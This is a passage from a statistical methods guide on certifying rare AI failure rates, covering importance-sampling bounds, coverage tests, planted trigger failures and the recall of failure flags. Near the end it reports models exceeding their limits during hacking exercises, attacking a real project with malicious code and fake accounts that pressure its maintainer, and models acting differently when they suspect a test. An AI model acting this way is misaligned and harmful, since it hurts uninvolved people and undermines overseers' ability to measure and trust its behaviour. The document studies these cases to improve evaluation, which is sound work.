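Exact limits within groups don't work for a smooth proposal because it can give every input a different weight. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) derived a limit for this case in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*. They wanted to check sets of starting conditions from which a simplified model predicts that a vehicle will stay safe. Their proposal is a defensive mixture, which draws a share λ of its samples from the original distribution and the rest from a region where a learned model predicts failures. The largest possible weight is therefore W = 1/λ.

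Let Z̄ be the average of the weighted verdicts over N runs, V their sample variance, and β the tolerated error. Then, with probability at least 1 − β,

p ≤ Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)).

The theorem as printed has the last term inside the square root, but the proof derives the version above. The middle term resembles the margin in the normal approximation. The last term allows for heavily weighted failures that the sample may have missed. The bound holds for any number of runs, regardless of how good the learned model is. But it requires independent draws from a proposal fixed in advance, so runs used to train the proposal can't be used to compute the bound.

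Dietrich and colleagues tested the bound on a car that must brake behind another and on a simulated drone with 12 state variables. For the car, the true failure rate was 0.00845, and the gap between the bound and that rate shrank roughly as 1/N, while the gap for the exact binomial limit from plain sampling shrank only as 1/√N. For the drone, the learned region missed some of the failures. With a million runs and a tolerated error of one in a million, the bound was still 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from plain sampling and a reference rate of 0.0137.

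At much lower rates, the last term dominates. With β = 0.05, it is about 8.6W/N, while the rule of three gives 3/N. The table compares the limits in the running example. The mixture uses λ = 0.9 so that it also makes about 90,000 draws from the original distribution.

| Method | 95% upper limit | How often the limit reaches the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | about 12% |
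| Bootstrap | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | about 12% |
| Exact limits within groups | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ | at least 95% |
| Largest-weight bound | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | at least 95% |
| Plain sampling, no failures | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | at least 95% |

With λ = 0.1, the largest-weight bound would be at least 8.6 × 10⁻⁴. The guaranteed limit is even looser for the altered language models that Yang and colleagues use as proposals. An evaluator could cap the weights at 2 by generating half the outputs with the original model. But with the roughly 1,100 outputs that their method needed for rates between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the guaranteed upper limit would still be at least 1.6%.

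None of the guaranteed upper limits in the table is lower than the one from plain sampling. The flag is much more useful for a lower limit. The flagged failures alone show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at least 8.5 × 10⁻⁶. One failure in 100,000 plain runs would show only that it is at least 5.1 × 10⁻⁷. With a hybrid estimate, it can therefore take far fewer runs to show that a system fails too often than to show that it is safe.

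To report a much lower upper limit, the evaluator has to assume something about the failures the runs did not sample, such as the shape of a tail, a prior or a flag's high recall. The evaluator has to test that assumption separately.

### Measuring coverage on common failures

One way to test the interval is to use a failure common enough to measure by plain sampling. Suppose lowering the judge's threshold raises the failure rate to 10⁻³. A million plain runs would measure this rate to within about 3%. The evaluator can then repeat the hybrid evaluation 1,000 times and count how often the interval contains the measured rate. If the true coverage is 95%, the interval will usually contain it in 94% to 96% of the repeats.

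This test can approve a bad method if it is run carelessly. Suppose the flag again has a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.09, so it now fires on 1% of inputs. An evaluator who scales down the budget in proportion makes 100 flagged runs and 900 unflagged ones. The two-sided normal interval then covers the true rate about 90% of the time, but in the real evaluation the same method covers it only about 15% of the time. With so few flagged runs, the interval is wide enough to include the true rate even when the estimate misses the unflagged failures.

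Keeping the full 100,000 runs would also hide the fault, because about nine unflagged failures would appear. Making 10,000 flagged runs and 900 unflagged ones would reproduce it, because the expected number of failures would match the real evaluation, with 900 in the flagged group and 0.09 in the unflagged group. In practice the evaluator doesn't know how many unflagged failures to expect, so the test should cover a range of unflagged sample sizes.

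The test should also record whether an interval that misses the true probability is too low or too high, because an interval that is too low 5% of the time is more dangerous than one that is too high equally often.

The evaluator can then raise the judge's threshold again and repeat the test at 10⁻⁴ and, if the budget allows, 10⁻⁵, because a method that works well at one rate can fail at a lower one. Yang and colleagues tested Dorman and colleagues' Markov chain method on events with known rates, giving it 1.38 times the compute of their own method. It estimated moderately frequent events accurately but never sampled events rarer than about 10⁻⁵.

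### Few published tests, and none at very low rates

Merad and colleagues tested the coverage of prediction-powered intervals on a failure that occurred about half the time. Kim and colleagues appear to have published the only coverage test for rarer language-model failures. Their lowest estimated rate was 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, so coverage at 10⁻⁵ or below appears to have no published test.

Kim and colleagues required at least 98 of 100 nominal 99% intervals to contain the reference rate, but a method with true coverage of 95% would pass this check 12% of the time. They tried many combinations of proposal and sample size, so some settings with poor coverage probably passed.

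Their upper limits for cases with no observed failures also look too low. They report 5.3 × 10⁻⁶, which is the exact limit for a million independent runs, but their runs reused stored answers to about 100,000 inputs. In one case, each run was a majority vote of 16 answers, and there were only 16 stored answers per input. That gives one independent vote per input, or about 100,000 in total, for which the exact limit is about 5.3 × 10⁻⁵.

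*Scoring What Matters* (2026) measures coverage in simulations with a fixed prompt, and cautions that the results do not establish coverage for real models. It also notes that, in any such test, several separate 95% intervals are not guaranteed a 95% chance of all being right (for three intervals, the guarantee is only 85%), and that an ordinary interval is valid only if the number of runs is fixed in advance. An evaluator who keeps adding runs until the interval looks good enough needs a confidence sequence, a wider kind of interval that stays valid whenever the evaluator stops.

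Yang and colleagues also had reference rates, but instead of interval coverage, they reported the error that 95% of repeated estimates stayed within. They avoided relative mean squared error because a few extreme overestimates can dominate it. An estimate 100 times too high adds 9,801 to the sum of squared relative errors, while an underestimate adds at most 1, so an average over a few repetitions can look good just because it included no extreme overestimate. Their measure shows how accurate a method is when the true rate is known, but not whether the interval from a single evaluation would contain that rate.

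### Planting a failure of known rate

When failures are too rare to count, an evaluator can create one whose rate is known. For example, a program could insert three unusual features into prompts, with each feature appearing independently in one prompt in 100. The evaluator then fine-tunes a copy of the model to fail when all three are present, which happens in one prompt in a million. The evaluator can estimate how reliably this trigger works from a few hundred runs with all three features. If it works 95% of the time, the planted failure rate is 9.5 × 10⁻⁷.

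The evaluator must also test prompts that contain only two of the features. These are about 300 times as common as the full trigger, so if the model fails on one in 300 of them, the real failure rate is double the intended one. The people who build the flag and the estimate should not know the trigger.

Each planted failure tests one upper limit. If 59 limits in a row are above the planted rates, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the method's limits hold at least 95% of the time for planted failures of that type. Failures that arise in ordinary training may be harder to detect, so the planted ones should work in varied ways, including some that the flag seems likely to miss.

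Yang and colleagues' token events come close to such a test, since even the rarest have reference values with standard errors of about 1%. But each event came with a score designed for it, so the events test the sampling method, not whether an approximation would detect an unfamiliar failure.

Another check is to build a second estimate on a different approximation. Suppose a second flag, based on the prompt's wording instead of activations, gives a flagged failure rate of 6 × 10⁻⁶, while the original gives 9 × 10⁻⁶. If both intervals are narrow, the second flag must be missing at least a third of the failures. The evaluator can also measure what share of the failures found by the second flag are caught by the original. This share estimates the original flag's recall if the two flags miss failures independently, but overestimates it if both tend to miss the same unusual failures.

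### Twenty-nine failures, all flagged

The most direct test of recall uses failures that the evaluator found without using the flag. If the recall is R, the chance that the flag fires on all m randomly drawn failures is Rᵐ. With R = 0.9 and m = 29, this is 4.7%. So if the flag fires on all 29, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its recall is at least 90%. If it misses one, the evaluator needs 46 failures in total for the same claim. Supporting a recall of at least 99% with the same confidence takes 299 failures without a miss.

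In the running example, finding 29 failures by plain sampling takes about 2.9 million runs. Those runs alone would give an upper limit of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ on the failure rate. Dividing the flagged group's upper limit by a recall of 0.9 gives about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is only slightly lower and relies on two separate confidence statements. Measuring recall this way is therefore worthwhile mainly if the evaluator can reuse the result, perhaps for later versions of the system, though a later version may fail in new ways that the flag doesn't catch.

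The calculation assumes that the 29 failures are a random sample of all failures. Red-teamers or an automated search might find 29 failures in a tiny fraction of the runs that random sampling would need, but those failures would not be a random sample. Suppose 60% of failures come from blunt requests, which the flag always catches, and 40% come from subtle ones, which it never catches. If the search finds only blunt requests, all 29 failures will be flagged, and the formula will support a recall of 90% when the true recall is 60%. Many of the failures may also be variations of one attack, which together provide little more evidence than a single observation.

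A targeted search is more informative when it finds an unflagged failure than when it finds none, because one such failure proves that the flag has a gap. Searchers should therefore try to evade the flag, and at least some of them should work without knowing how it was built.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that missed a failure. The company was looking for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. It used an AI agent to find transcripts of tests that might have had internet access, scanned about 141,000 of them, and found three incidents. The agent had overlooked a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff came across these while collecting material for an outside review and found a fourth incident among them.

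Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and a language model reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Even if the four were a random sample of all such incidents, finding all of them would show with 95% confidence only that the search's recall is at least 47%. Anthropic also already knew about the four when it designed the search, which makes the evidence weaker still.

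### Errors that more runs cannot reveal

These intervals all describe how often the failure test returns 1 on the test inputs under the test conditions. The failure test, the inputs, and the conditions can each differ from what the evaluator cares about.

Errors in the failure test distort the estimate most where the weights are largest. With the earlier judge, which wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000, the 90,000 unflagged runs would produce about nine false alarms, each adding 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to the estimate. A person can check nine outputs. Finding failures that the judge missed is harder, because it requires checking a sample of the many outputs it passed.

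Wrong answer keys can cause a similar problem in benchmarks. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, in which leading models still failed on about 0.1% of problems after researchers corrected the key. Before the correction, errors in the key would have counted as model errors. Kim and colleagues' own templates calculate each answer from a formula.

A change in the inputs can also matter far more than sampling error. On one of the templates, Kim and colleagues estimated Gemini's failure rate as 9.5 × 10⁻⁴, with a 99% interval of plus or minus 1.4%. The number 35 appeared in 81% of those failures, although it was one of nine equally common values. If users asked about 35 twice as often, the failure rate would rise by about 79%. If no input is more than c times as common in deployment as in the test, an evaluator can allow for such changes by multiplying the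 interval's upper limit by c. No such c exists if deployment includes inputs that the test distribution leaves out.

Finally, a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with access to the open internet. The model attacked a real, unrelated software project by submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code.

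According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. If the runs were independent, the exact 95% interval for this rate is 10% to 36%. This interval applies only to the test conditions, in which the safeguards on Anthropic's general-release models were switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions to find out what they can do.

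In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported how eight models behaved in 100 simulated versions of such an exercise. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Anthropic's later Opus 5.5 in none.

Suspicion could have biased these rates in either direction. A model that believes its targets are simulated may attack them more readily than it would attack real ones. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may be too high. A model that recognises a test of its alignment may hold back, which would make its rate too low. The newer Anthropic models recognised such tests much more often than Mythos 5 did, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently attribute the newer models' lower attack rates to better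 alignment.

An example shows how large this error can be. Suppose a model suspects a test in 99% of 100,000 runs, and never fails when it does. If no run fails, only the 1,000 runs without suspicion provide evidence about its behaviour in deployment. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 3 × 10⁻³, a hundred times higher than the limit it would give for all the runs.

The share of runs in which a model suspects it is being tested is hard to measure. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in its written reasoning in 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time.

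A model's answers about what is harmful are also a poor guide to what it will do. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the original incident with up to 16 pieces of evidence in Mythos 5's notes that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. When asked separately, the model usually said, given this evidence, that an attack would harm a real person. It still attacked in every run with all 16 additions. A structural approximation based on the model's own judgements of harm could therefore have very low recall. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even if the model says it is in a simulation.

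### What to report with a rare failure rate

An evaluator should show which part of a reported failure rate comes from runs and which part depends on the approximation. They should also say how the method balances overestimates against underestimates, since a scoring rule that penalises underestimates more heavily favours methods that overestimate. The table lists what else to report, with figures from the running example where available.

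| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| System | Model version, tools, and which safeguards were on |
| Inputs | The distribution, and how deployment is likely to differ from it |
| Failure test | The judge, its threshold, and its error rates on outputs that people checked |
| Runs | 10,000 flagged with 900 failures, and 90,000 unflagged with none, fixed in advance |
| Estimate | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Effect of one more failure | One unflagged failure would add 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
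| Limits valid for any flag | At least 8.5 × 10⁻⁶, and at most 4.4 × 10⁻⁵, each with 95% confidence |
| Upper limit if recall is at least 90% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Evidence for that recall | How many failures were found without the flag, by what method, and how many it caught |
| Coverage tests | The lowest failure rate tested, the coverage there, and the direction of the misses |
| Suspicion of a test | The share of runs in which the model showed it, and how the evaluator measured this |
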